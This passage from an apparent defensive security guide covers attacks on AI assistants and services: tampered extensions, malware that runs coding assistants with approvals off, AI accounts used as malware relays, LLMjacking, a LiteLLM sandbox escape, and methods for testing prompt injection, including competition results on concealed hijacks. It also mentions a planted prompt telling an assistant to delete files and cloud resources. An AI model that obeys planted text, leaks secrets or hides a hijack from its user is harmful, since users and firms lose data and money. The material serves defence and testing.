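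The package was labelled as Anthropic's extension, and most of it was genuine. Someone had inserted 66 lines ahead of the normal code. These added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for remote login to the machine, with a label that suggested routine telemetry. They also opened a connection to the attacker, set themselves to run again later, and sent details of the computer, including the names of stored secrets but not their values.

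Cursor pointed out that the remote login would have failed on most Mac and Windows machines, because turning on that service requires administrator rights, but the attacker's key and the startup entries remained on those machines. Nobody has reported further malware or publicly tied the attack to a state. Users with automatic updates on could have received the malicious version without doing anything. Anthropic released a clean version, 2.1.314.

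In an earlier case, in July 2025, an attacker got a malicious prompt into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension for VS Code. The prompt told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon replaced the release and said a syntax error had kept the prompt from running. Comparing an extension with the publisher's own copy would have exposed the Cursor package but not this release, because Amazon had published the malicious copy itself.

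Packages that support AI tools carry the same risk. LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests to many AI models, so it often holds the keys to all of them. Cornelißen notes that LiteLLM release 1.107.0, in October 2026, stole credentials. This was separate from the LiteLLM flaw that attackers used to take over access to models. UNC6780 used malware to take tokens from the memory of the automated systems that build and publish software. The tokens let it release tampered packages that passed automated trust checks, a common safeguard.

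Attackers have also published malicious add-ons, called skills, for the agent OpenClaw. A skill can mix instructions for the model with programs to run, so a reviewer has to read both. Some attackers don't use the marketplaces. Vincent and Rousseau (2026), in *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware*, tracked a campaign that imitated Claude Code and other developer tools on 88 domains to spread password-stealing software. A firm can avoid much of this risk by giving its developers one approved place to download each tool.

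Attackers could also tamper with the model itself. In an October 2026 experiment, researchers trained harmful behaviour into a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. This was a laboratory result, with no known victims. The risk matters mainly to firms that download open models, because checking settings files and code would not reveal the change. Firms can use a file's hash, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, to confirm that a download matches the published model, but not that the published model is safe.

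### Malware that uses the assistant already installed

The QUIETVAULT malware reached developers in August 2025 through malicious versions of Nx, a widely used set of tools for building software. It looked for command-line AI assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on the victim's computer. If it found one, it started the assistant with approval prompts turned off and asked it to list files that might contain keys or cryptocurrency wallets.

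Because they used an assistant, the attackers didn't have to write a detailed search program, and the activity could pass for a developer's normal work. But they depended on a model that might refuse. Ordinary malware can run the same kind of search without that risk. Datadog Security Labs examined a credential stealer with a fixed list of more than 100 sensitive locations, including the configuration files of AI tools. Those files are worth stealing because of what they contain. Claude Code, for example, keeps account details and MCP server settings in one of them. UNC6780 collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

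Malware in 2026 more often used the assistant as a launcher. The npm packages from May had Claude Code rerun their program at the start of every session in the affected project, and Hades used four different tools to launch its stealer. This is more reliable than asking a model for help, because the launch does not depend on the model's output.

Firms can look for traces of both uses. People normally start a coding assistant from a terminal or an editor, so one started by a package installer is worth investigating, especially if it ran with approvals turned off. A managed setting that forbids bypass mode should also prevent Claude Code from running without approvals. An assistant that starts an unfamiliar program within seconds of opening may have a malicious hook.

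### Reviewing a repository and its tools

The review begins with the files that can run a command or steer a model. The main ones are listed below, but somebody should check the list every few months because products often add new file locations.

| Location | What to look for |
|---|---|
| `.claude/settings.json` and `.claude/settings.local.json` | Hooks, credential helpers, permissions, environment variables and plugins |
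| `.gemini/settings.json` | Commands and tool settings for Gemini CLI |
| `.vscode/tasks.json` | Tasks that start when someone opens the folder |
| `.mcp.json` | MCP servers that the project adds |
| `.cursor/rules/`, `AGENTS.md`, `CLAUDE.md` and `.github/copilot-instructions.md` | Standing instructions to the model |
| `package.json` and other build files | Scripts that run during installation or a build |
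| `.git/hooks/` on each machine | Commands that run when a developer commits or pushes code |
| `~/.claude/settings.json` on each machine | Settings that apply to every project that the developer opens |

The last two are easy to miss because they exist only on the developer's machine, so a review of the shared repository will not show them. `.mcp.json` also does not list every MCP server that a session can load, since users and plugins can add others.

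**Approval for changes.** On GitHub, the CODEOWNERS file can name the people responsible for each path. Cornelißen recommends an entry for the assistants' settings. The entry has little effect unless the repository also requires the owners' approval and blocks direct changes to its main branch. Otherwise, an attacker with a stolen token can add a hook without approval, as Hades did. The CODEOWNERS file also needs an assigned owner, or an attacker could edit it first. At least one approver should understand what a hook does, and nobody should be able to approve their own change.

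Reviewers should check a settings file's history as well as its current version, because an attacker may have added a hook and removed it a week later. The command `git log --all -p -- .claude/settings.json` lists the recorded changes to that file and the name attached to each. Anyone can write any name on a commit, so reviewers should compare the results with the hosting service's own record of which account made each change. That record also shows when each access token was created and used. As MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE's tokens showed, a token's label can be misleading, so reviewers should ask the supposed owner about it.

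**Compare each command with its purpose.** A hook that runs the team's formatter after an edit is easy to explain. One that contacts an outside address whenever a session starts needs a very good explanation. Other warning signs include:

- text that someone has encoded so that a reader can't tell what it does
- a program stored among settings files
- a rule that removes an approval step
- a settings change hidden in a commit that claims to correct a spelling mistake
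- the same change appearing in many repositories within minutes

Reviewers should check hooks for more than shell commands. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* explains that a hook can also call a web address, use an MCP tool or send a prompt to a model.

**These files need checking again after an agent has worked**, because an agent that has followed planted instructions can change them itself. Docker's *Workspace trust* advises developers to review files that can run code before they commit, build or open the project in an editor. This applies even if the agent worked in a sandbox, because a file it leaves behind may later run outside it.

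**A firm can pin and verify extensions and packages.** Pinning means staying on an exact version until someone approves another. A lockfile can record each package's version and hash, so that the installer rejects a file whose contents have changed. The version number alone is weak evidence that a package is genuine, since whoever tampers with it can write any number on it. The firm can also keep a list of approved extensions, turn off their automatic updates and distribute copies that it has checked against the publisher's.

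Waiting briefly before installing new releases is an easy way to reduce the risk of installing a malicious one. A firm that waited one day would have avoided the malicious Cursor extension. But the delay also leaves known flaws unpatched for longer, and attackers now quickly turn published fixes into working attacks. A sensible rule is to hold routine releases for a few days and let a named person approve urgent security fixes sooner, after checking that the publisher has announced them.

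Deleting a malicious hook stops new infections but does not clean machines that have already run it. A reviewer who finds one should save a copy of the file and its history, tell colleagues not to open the project, and report the hook to whoever handles security incidents.

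## Spotting AI services used as relays and stolen access to models

Checking an assistant's settings files and extensions can miss two kinds of attack, because neither changes the assistant. In a relay attack, malware already on a machine exchanges messages with its operator through an AI service. In LLMjacking, an outsider uses a firm's paid access to AI models. A relay leaves traces in the victim's network logs but adds nothing to its AI bill, since the attacker uses an account from elsewhere. Stolen access does appear on the bill, though often not in the network logs, because the thief can call the model from any computer.

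### Commands hidden in an OpenAI account

Security teams look for connections to unfamiliar servers, which may be sending commands to malware. A connection to OpenAI stands out much less in a firm that uses OpenAI's models every day. Encryption also hides the content of the traffic, so an ordinary network log shows only which service a machine contacted and how much data it sent.

Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025) describes a backdoor that exploited this in a real intrusion. Microsoft's incident responders found it in July 2025, in a network where the intruders had been for several months, and concluded that the purpose was long-term espionage. Microsoft names neither the victim nor the group, so the report doesn't support attributing the case to a particular state.

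The backdoor used OpenAI's Assistants API, an interface that let developers build assistants and store messages for them. It never called a model. The attackers used the account as a letterbox:

1. The malware opened the account with a key stored in its own code and registered the infected machine by name.
2. It read the account's list of assistants, where a one-word description told it to wait or to collect a command.
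3. It fetched the encrypted command, deleted the message from the account and ran the command on the victim's machine.
4. It posted the encrypted result as a new message and added an entry to the list so that the attackers would know to collect it.

Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled the key and the account. The interface had worked as OpenAI designed it, so there was no flaw to patch. OpenAI had scheduled the interface for retirement in August 2026, but any service that stores messages for an account could be used as a relay in the same way.

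In early 2026, Check Point demonstrated a relay that needed neither a key nor an account. A program on the test machine asked the web version of Grok or Microsoft Copilot to open an address that the researchers controlled. The address carried data out, and the assistant's answer carried commands back. Unlike SesameOp, this was only a demonstration, but disabling an account, as OpenAI did in response to SesameOp, cannot stop a relay that doesn't use one. Vendors would have to require a login or restrict which pages the assistant opens for anonymous visitors.

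### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Some malware does use the model, sending it a prompt from the victim's machine and running whatever it returns. Google has documented three families that do this for quite different purposes.

| | PROMPTSTEAL | HONESTCUE | PROMPTSPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, through the hosting platform Hugging Face | Gemini | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
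| Purpose | Write Windows commands that collect system details and documents | Write code that downloads and starts more malware | Choose where to tap and swipe on an Android phone |
| Who used it | APT28, a group linked to Russia | No known group | Google names no group |
| Use against victims | Confirmed, in Ukraine | Not confirmed; probably a proof of concept | Not confirmed; Google names no victim |

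The malware PROMPTSTEAL, which Ukraine's CERT-UA calls LAMEHUG, was disguised as an image generator. While the user typed requests for pictures, it queried a language model for commands to copy office documents, PDFs and text files from the user's folders. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers' server. It was the first malware Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen query a language model in live operations.

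HONESTCUE requests a short program from an AI model and compiles it in memory, so the downloaded malware need not be saved to disk, where a scanner might find it. The prompt looks like a routine programming question, so the model is unlikely to refuse it. Google Threat Intelligence Group suspects that a single developer or small group is behind HONESTCUE, partly because one account submitted all the samples to VirusTotal, a public malware-scanning service.

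PROMPTSPY sends Gemini a goal and a description of what is on the phone's screen, then turns the answer into taps and swipes. ESET, which discovered PROMPTSPY, found that it used this method to pin itself in the list of recent apps, which helped it stay on the phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks the developers meant to use PROMPTSPY for other tasks too, because the goal is separate from the main prompt.

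Malware that calls a model can vary its commands or code, so scanners that look for a fixed pattern may miss it. But the attacker then depends on the model's provider, which can read the prompts and close the account. Google, for example, disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY. The model may also refuse a request or return a command that doesn't work, and a routine product change, such as retiring a model, can break the malware. To avoid this, the developer of PROMPTFLUX, an experimental program designed to have Gemini rewrite its code, chose a model name that always points to the latest version.

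Losing an account may only delay an attacker who has others. PROMPTSPY's operators can send it new Gemini keys without reinstalling it. PROMPTSTEAL probably used stolen tokens, in which case cancelling a token would mainly inconvenience its rightful owner. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw UNC5673, a China-nexus group, use software that pools Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. Another China-nexus group, UNC6201, tried a script that registers premium accounts and cancels them immediately.

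### LLMjacking and the bill

Sysdig, a cloud security company, dates LLMjacking to May 2024. Attackers get in by finding access keys in public code, stealing login sessions or breaking into exposed servers. The operator pays for the attackers' requests, and its own applications may stop working once those requests use up its quota.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant and published on 2 November, draws on real incidents. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes its finding that charges in individual incidents exceeded $100,000 in a single day and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports a case with more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, an average of over 17 a second. An operator who reviews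 the bill once a month would discover such misuse far too late.

These figures should not be combined, because no published source links the half-million requests and the $100,000 day to the same incident. CyberInsider's *LLMjacking attacks escalate, driving costs to over $100,000/day* had already used the $100,000 figure, taking it from Sysdig's work in 2024, where it described a potential daily cost. Google's figure is for charges it observed. Neither figure is an average, and firms call in Mandiant only when an incident is fairly bad.

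The charges grow so fast because criminals resell stolen access. They put stolen keys behind a gateway, which Google calls an "LLM Mixer", and sell subscriptions to it. One such service charged customers about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and passed almost $1 million in costs to a single victim, according to Sugue. Attackers also search for more access to steal. Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoy AI servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. The attacks were real, but because the servers were decoys, the figure doesn't measure harm to businesses.

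A firm that doesn't use AI can still become a victim. In several of Google's cases, the intruder switched on a model service that the organisation had never activated. Red Sky Alliance describes a case investigated by Fortinet in which someone used a leaked Amazon cloud key with administrator rights to create a new user and then subscribe to models. The key was long-lived, meaning it works until somebody cancels it.

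Google links the resale trade to financially motivated criminals, but UNC6508, a suspected state-linked group, has stolen AI resources for its own work by running an open model in its victims' clouds. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) notes that the group has targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America. To detect this kind of theft, the operator would have to notice the extra computing power, such as rented machines with the graphics chips that AI models run on.

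### LiteLLM and CVE-2026-40217

LiteLLM, a gateway that passes a firm's requests to AI models, gives each user or application a "virtual key" with limited rights. This makes budgets easy to set, but an intruder who takes over the gateway may get access to every model behind it.

In its report of 16 November 2026, Google described an attacker who exploited the LiteLLM flaw CVE-2026-40217. Cornelißen finds that this description and the maintainers' advisory differ on what access an attacker needs at the start. Google reported that the flaw let the holder of a restricted virtual key obtain full administrator credentials, but according to the advisory, an attacker normally needs administrator access before using the flaw.

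The flaw is in a feature for testing custom guardrails, the checks an operator writes for prompts and answers. LiteLLM ran the test code in a sandbox, but an attacker could escape it and run code in the gateway. In the standard Docker image, a ready-made installation package, that code had full control of the container. Google's description of the flaw implies a greater risk to firms, because an attacker could get in through any employee or application with a virtual key.

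OSV's *LiteLLM has a sandbox escape in custom-code guardrail* (2026) gives the flaw two severity scores, 8.8 assuming an attacker with low privileges and 7.5 assuming one with high privileges.

Both accounts could be true if the attacker first became an administrator by some other means. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes two other flaws that, used together, let an ordinary user become an administrator. The attacker may also have guessed the gateway's master key. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to the vulnerable feature on its decoy servers between 15 April and 24 May 2026, each with a guess at the master key. Such guesses could work on some servers. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, scanned roughly 3,000 public LiteLLM servers and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no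 login. Google has not said which route its attacker took.

The flaw affects versions from 1.81.8, and the advisory lists both 1.83.10 and 1.83.11 as the fixed version. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2601* (2026) tells operators to install 1.83.11 or later. Operators should install the newest release they have verified, because in September Shriki's team found another way to run code through the custom guardrails. Those who cannot update at once can block requests to `/guardrails/test_custom_code` before they reach the gateway. If outsiders could reach the server, the operator should replace the master key after updating, and preferably the stored provider keys too.

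### Signs in the logs and on the bill

The signs below follow from how the attacks work, and some have innocent explanations. For example, an overnight job that summarises customer complaints also contacts a model when nobody is at work.

| Pattern | Program | Account | Volume | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay through an AI service | One with no reason to use AI, or a browser process that nobody opened | One that the firm doesn't own, or none | Small exchanges, repeated for days | Regular intervals, including when nobody is logged in |
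| Malware that calls a model | An unapproved app that then runs commands, compiles code or copies files | The attacker's, or one stolen from a third party | A few calls for PROMPTSTEAL; a continuing series for PROMPTSPY | Whenever the malware runs, so the time is a weak sign |
| LLMjacking | Often nothing on the firm's machines | The firm's own: a new user, or an old key that calls an unfamiliar model | Tiny test requests, then a surge | Around the clock, or outside the application's usual hours |
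| LiteLLM takeover | The gateway, when it starts a program that it does not normally run | An unexpected administrator, or a virtual key with new rights | Requests to the guardrail test path, then a surge | No typical hours |

**Relays.** Microsoft published a search that lists every program contacting OpenAI's API, on how many devices and on how many days. An approved chat app on 300 laptops is probably harmless, while a program that contacts OpenAI every day from one server needs an explanation. A program's name is not enough to clear it, because the SesameOp intruders loaded malicious code into genuine Visual Studio developer tools. A program found on only a few devices can still be part of a wider intrusion. In the SesameOp case, malicious processes passed commands to other programs inside the network, so one machine with an outside connection could have controlled several others.

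**Malware that calls models.** A call to a model may look ordinary, especially from a program that claims to generate images. The program's later behaviour is better evidence. On Android, an unfamiliar app with accessibility permission deserves attention, since PROMPTSPY uses that permission to read the screen. Company network monitoring may miss all of the app's traffic if the phone uses mobile data.

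**LLMjacking.** One early sign of stolen access is the unauthorised activation of a model service, which Google recommends always treating as a critical incident. Another is a request that limits the answer to a single token, which thieves use to check whether a key works. Defenders may have little time to react. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacker behind October's malicious LiteLLM release was testing stolen Amazon logins for access to models within about four and a half hours of uploading it.

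Alerts also need to cover the whole organisation's spending. One attacker repeatedly created and deleted service accounts, which are used by programs instead of people, and watched the victim's billing page to see how much each had cost. The attacker might never have reached a limit set on each account, but the organisation's daily total would have risen quickly.

### Why blocking AI domains is not enough

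Blocking `api.openai.com` would have cut off SesameOp, but also every approved application that uses the same address, because a domain filter cannot distinguish between them. Staff who need the service will ask for exceptions, and malware on an exempt machine can then reach it too. Attackers can also move to another provider. PROMPTSTEAL used Hugging Face, where many developers have good reasons to download models.

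Blocking every AI service on a firm's office network does not stop LLMjacking (the use of stolen access to AI models) when the thief sends requests directly from an outside computer to the cloud provider. The firm could still be billed for half a million requests.

Blocking works better on machines that don't need AI, such as a payroll server or a domain controller, which manages logins. Elsewhere, an operator can allow specific programs to reach specific services and investigate any other connections. Sending approved requests through a company gateway makes this easier, because any direct connection to a model provider is then suspicious. But the gateway would hold the firm's model keys, so it should not be reachable from the internet or keep its default master key.

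## Testing how easily an AI tool can be hijacked

A firm can detect an attack from its logs and bills only after the attack has begun. A test can show earlier whether planted text can steer an assistant into a harmful action, and a small firm can run a useful test. The firm should test the product as staff will use it, with the firm's own permissions and system instructions, because results for the model alone may not apply to the product.

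### A test that an operator can run

Suppose the wholesaler wants to test the assistant that summarises its clerk's email. The tester first writes down the harmful outcome in a form that a program can check, such as "the assistant calls the mail tool with an outside recipient and the marker text in the message". "The assistant leaks data" would be too vague. An assistant that can also delete mail or approve invoices needs a test for each of those actions as well as for theft.

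The marker is data that the tester plants for the assistant to find. It should unlock nothing and have no use in the task, so any outgoing request containing it is a leak. How the marker is described can change the result. Rahman and Kim gave GPT-4o two versions of the same malicious page. The model sent the secret in all ten runs when the page called it a signature, and in none of twenty when the page called it a credential. A test that uses only a fake password may therefore make an assistant look safer than it is, so the tester should also plant something that looks less sensitive, such as an invented contract price.

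Searching outgoing requests for the exact marker can also miss leaks, because the model could reliably rewrite the secret in five of the six encodings that Rahman and Kim tried. It is safer to flag every request to an unapproved destination and then read its contents.

Mock tools replace the real ones during the test. A mock mail tool records the recipient and the message and returns a normal confirmation, but sends nothing. Mocks cannot catch every leak. For example, Copilot leaked data when a browser loaded an image or a font, which a mock mail tool would not have recorded. To test for leaks through the display, the firm needs the real product, a separate account that holds only invented data, and its own receiving server. Rahman and Kim tested ChatGPT in much the same way.

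The tester then runs each task twice, once with clean content and once with planted instructions. The clean run matters because assistants also do harm without an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplaces, where ambiguous instructions and complex permissions made mistakes likely. Although the model was told when to ask the user for approval, it caused an unintended harmful outcome in 3.0% of cases overall and leaked data in 4.5% of the cases that tested for leaks. If the clerk's assistant leaks the marker in a clean run, a better defence against planted text will not fix that leak.

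An assistant with memory also needs tests that span two sessions, with the planted text in one and the private data in the other. The tester will probably have to write these, because none of the benchmarks in Chu's survey of work up to April 2026 covers attacks that build up across sessions.

The tester reports how many poisoned runs ended in a hijack and how many ordinary tasks the assistant failed. An assistant that refused to open any email would have a perfect score on hijacks but be useless to the clerk. One design that Rahman and Kim tested stopped every attack but scored 90% on ordinary work. Whether that is a good trade depends on which tasks the assistant fails.

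A few runs prove little, because a model can respond differently to the same text. Rahman and Kim calculate that after 20 runs with no leaks, the true leak rate could still be as high as 16%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 200 runs with no leaks, the upper limit falls to 1.9%.

The firm should run the whole set before deployment and again whenever the vendor changes the model or the firm adds a tool, widens a permission or edits the system instructions. Even small edits call for a rerun, since deleting one phrase from a confidentiality rule reopened the leak in Rahman and Kim's experiment.

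### The public competition of 2026

Few firms can afford to test on the scale of the public competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran with AI developers and government institutes in the UK and US. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports the results. The 464 participants competed for a share of $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

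The organisers wrote 41 scenarios for three kinds of agent:

- 18 for agents that call tools, in areas such as shopping, healthcare, finance and home automation
- 15 for coding agents that edit files and run commands in a software project
- 8 for computer-use agents, which work from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard

Each scenario had an ordinary task, one place for the attacker's text and one harmful action. The action was always related to the task, which made it harder to spot. In one scenario, a user asks the agent for a summary of urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email and has to use it to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

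An attempt also failed if the agent's final answer gave the user a clue to the hijack. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model then scored the final answer for signs of the hijack. The organisers required concealment because people usually read only the final answer, even when the product also keeps a long record of tool calls.

Attackers succeeded against every model. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded least often, in 0.5% of attempts, followed by those on the smaller Sonnet 4.5 (1.0%) and Haiku 4.5 (1.3%). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, at 8.5%, and the GPT-5 models' rates were closer to Claude's than to Gemini's. These rates exclude four scenarios from a trial round. Attackers found at least one working attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the remaining 37 scenarios, and on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

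Overall, attacks succeeded most often in tool-calling scenarios, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. But Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both most vulnerable in computer use, where 16.2% of attempts against Gemini succeeded. A firm that plans to let an agent operate a desktop should therefore ask for the computer-use figure and ignore the average. Scores on a general test of scientific reasoning were no guide either, since their link with resistance to hijacking was weak and could have been chance.

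Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models and added newer ones.

| Model | Success rate in the competition | Success rate when rerunning attacks that had beaten at least one model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning on | 4.8% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 45% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Did not take part | 16% |

The rates in the right-hand column are higher because that column excludes the failed attempts. One family of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker who finds a good template can reuse it widely.

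Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single attempt, because the attackers could read the conversation up to that point, knew the exact action they had to cause and saw which tools the agent had used. A stranger who emails the wholesaler's clerk knows none of this. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off separate filters, which many real products use.

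This bound is weaker than it appears, because the published rates count only hijacks that the assistant concealed. Paying a thief is just as harmful if the assistant mentions it afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. About a quarter of Opus 4.5's hijacks were concealed, which implies a total rate of around 2%. The rules also gave the attacker only one turn, so it could not adapt to the agent's reply within the conversation, and most of the models ran with their reasoning mode off.

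### What developers report about newer models

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany new models. The table gives recent figures for the three main families.

| Model | Test | What the figure measures | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacks through outside content | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra, safeguards on | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan's 2026 competitions | At least one success in 15 attempts at a scenario | 8.5% |
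| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's prompt injection test | Success after 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent | 129 scenarios | Success in any scenario | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | The competition rerun | One try with each attack | 16% |

The Claude figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which cites Anthropic's system card. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a section on prompt injection in its system card. The figures there are more relevant to anyone choosing Fable 5.2. The Gemini figure comes from the competition's organisers, not from Google, and is for an older model than those Google now sells.

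Each developer's figures have improved quickly. The success rate of Gray Swan's attacks over 15 attempts fell from 27.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% against Astra, and from 5.5% against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 to 2.0% against Opus 5. Comparisons within one card are fairly reliable because the developer normally runs the same test on both models.

Comparing Astra's 8.5% with Opus 5's 2.0% is much riskier, even though both tests come from Gray Swan and allow 15 attempts. The comparison would be fair only if both developers used the same attacks, safeguards and settings. Gray Swan adds new attacks with each competition, so two tests with the same name may differ.

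Safeguards and the type of task can affect a result more than the choice of model. In February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, all 200 hijacking attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

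Buyers should also check where the attacks in a test come from. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly in the chat but on 3.77% of those in outside content. For someone worried about a stranger's email, only the higher figure is relevant, because email is outside content.

### Why a fixed set of attacks flatters a defence

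A fixed test set costs little to run and is easy to repeat, but it goes out of date, and developers can train against it, deliberately or not. OpenAI has dropped two of its older prompt injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time. A near-perfect score shows that a model resists the attacks in the test, but it is weak evidence of what a new attacker would achieve.

Test results also depend on which models the attacks had already beaten. Dziemian and colleagues found that none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates of 44 to 81%. A test set made up mainly of attacks that beat weak models would therefore give a strong model a nearly perfect score without showing where it fails. The competition's rerun has this bias, since most of its attacks had beaten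 the less resistant models.

A new model can look better than an old one for a similar reason. OpenAI built a separate test of how well models hold up against attempts to get around their refusals, using prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that low scores for those models were to be expected.

Fixed sets of attacks are still useful for checking whether an update has made a product easier to hijack. The wholesaler can keep its first 50 poisoned emails and run them after every change. If they all fail, that isn't evidence that the product would resist an attacker who has seen them fail and written a new one.

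### Attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known earlier study of adaptive attackers, who keep revising an attack when it fails. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that adaptive attacks easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0% in their original tests.

Work from 2026 supports that finding and suggests that tests with human attackers may understate the problem. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to write attacks and had it attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of the competition. GPT-Red, which had not been trained on these scenarios, found a working attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for the human attackers. The result also weakens the claim that the competition's rates are an upper bound, because that bound applies only to the people who took part, and a better attacker with the same information could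 exceed it.

OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models to resist attacks, which probably explains much of the improvement in Astra. But the 0.21% figure also comes from GPT-Red's attacks, so Astra was tested against the kind of attacker it had been trained to resist. For its test of refusals, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. A buyer should ask whether a developer took the same precaution with its prompt injection figures.

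Other results suggest that some defences can withstand serious attacks, contrary to the bleakest reading of *The Attacker Moves Second*. The gates that Shilov and colleagues built, for example, stopped most attacks from a model trained to beat them. A defence that has held up in this kind of test deserves more confidence than one that has blocked every attack on a public list.

An operator without an automated attacker can still run an adaptive test by having a colleague write a planted email, see what the assistant does and try again with a revised version, up to a fixed limit of perhaps 50 attempts. The report should give the limit along with the result, because a manager learns far more from "no success in 50 attempts by someone who knew the system instructions" than from "passed".

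### What a small success rate means over many attempts

A success rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For *p* = 0.5%, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the competition, 100 attempts give 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%.

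| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |

The last row is close to the rate for Opus 4.5 when unconcealed hijacks are included. *n* is the number of attacks, not the number of emails the assistant reads. Receiving 1,000 ordinary messages adds nothing to *n*, but a malicious email sent to each of 100 employees adds 100 to the firm's total if all their assistants read it.

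The formula also shows why a success rate can't be interpreted without the number of attempts it covers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 8.5% in the competition was a rate per attempt, which would give about a 74% chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% covers 15 attempts and corresponds to roughly 0.6% per attempt. The two tests used different attacks, so this conversion is only a rough guide.

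The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. In real attacks, earlier attempts can make later ones more or less likely to succeed.

The true risk is lower than the formula predicts when attempts tend to fail together. If a filter always catches a certain email, sending it 1,000 times achieves no more than sending it once. In the graphical interface, attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 17.8% success rate per attempt. If attempts were independent, at least one success in 200 would be practically certain, but the measured figure without safeguards was 78.6%. Some tasks or attacks were probably much harder than others, so repetition helped less. An operator who notices the first failed attempt and blocks the sender lowers the risk further.

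An attacker who learns from failure is more likely to succeed than a calculation based on independent attempts would suggest. Rahman and Kim's five versions of one malicious page worked 52% of the time on average. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 77% after two tries and 89% after three. Switching to a different version each time would raise those chances to 82% and 96%, because a version that never works would use up only one try. Attackers can also learn from each other. In the competition, successes against some models rose sharply after participants found a template that worked widely. A firm may therefore face an attack that somebody has already perfected on another customer of the same product, in which case the low average success rate of earlier attempts would understate the risk.

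## Reporting a flaw to the vendor and judging the fix

Tests sometimes reveal a flaw that only the vendor can fix. Testers usually report such flaws through coordinated disclosure, a procedure that developed around software that customers install. It is less suited to assistants that run on the vendor's servers, and vendors disagree about which of an assistant's failures count as flaws.

### From a strange answer to a published report

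Suppose the wholesaler's tester finds that a planted email makes the clerk's assistant send the marker text to an outside server. The tester should first reproduce the leak without touching anyone else's data, using their own accounts with only invented documents in them. Vendors require this in the rules of their bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Anthropic forbids researchers to compromise other people's accounts, to exploit a flaw further than needed to prove it or to keep any data they collect. X, whose bounty programme also takes reports about xAI's products, disqualifies anyone who accesses other users' private information. If the test passes through a third company's service, such as a connected calendar, that company's terms apply too.

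Because one successful run proves little, the tester should repeat the attack perhaps 20 times in fresh conversations and report how many runs succeeded, along with the product, model, settings and time of each run. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of planted text that hijacks a user's agent only if the attack works at least 50% of the time. That threshold is a reasonable way to sort reports, but an attack that falls below it can still be dangerous because an attacker can try more than once.

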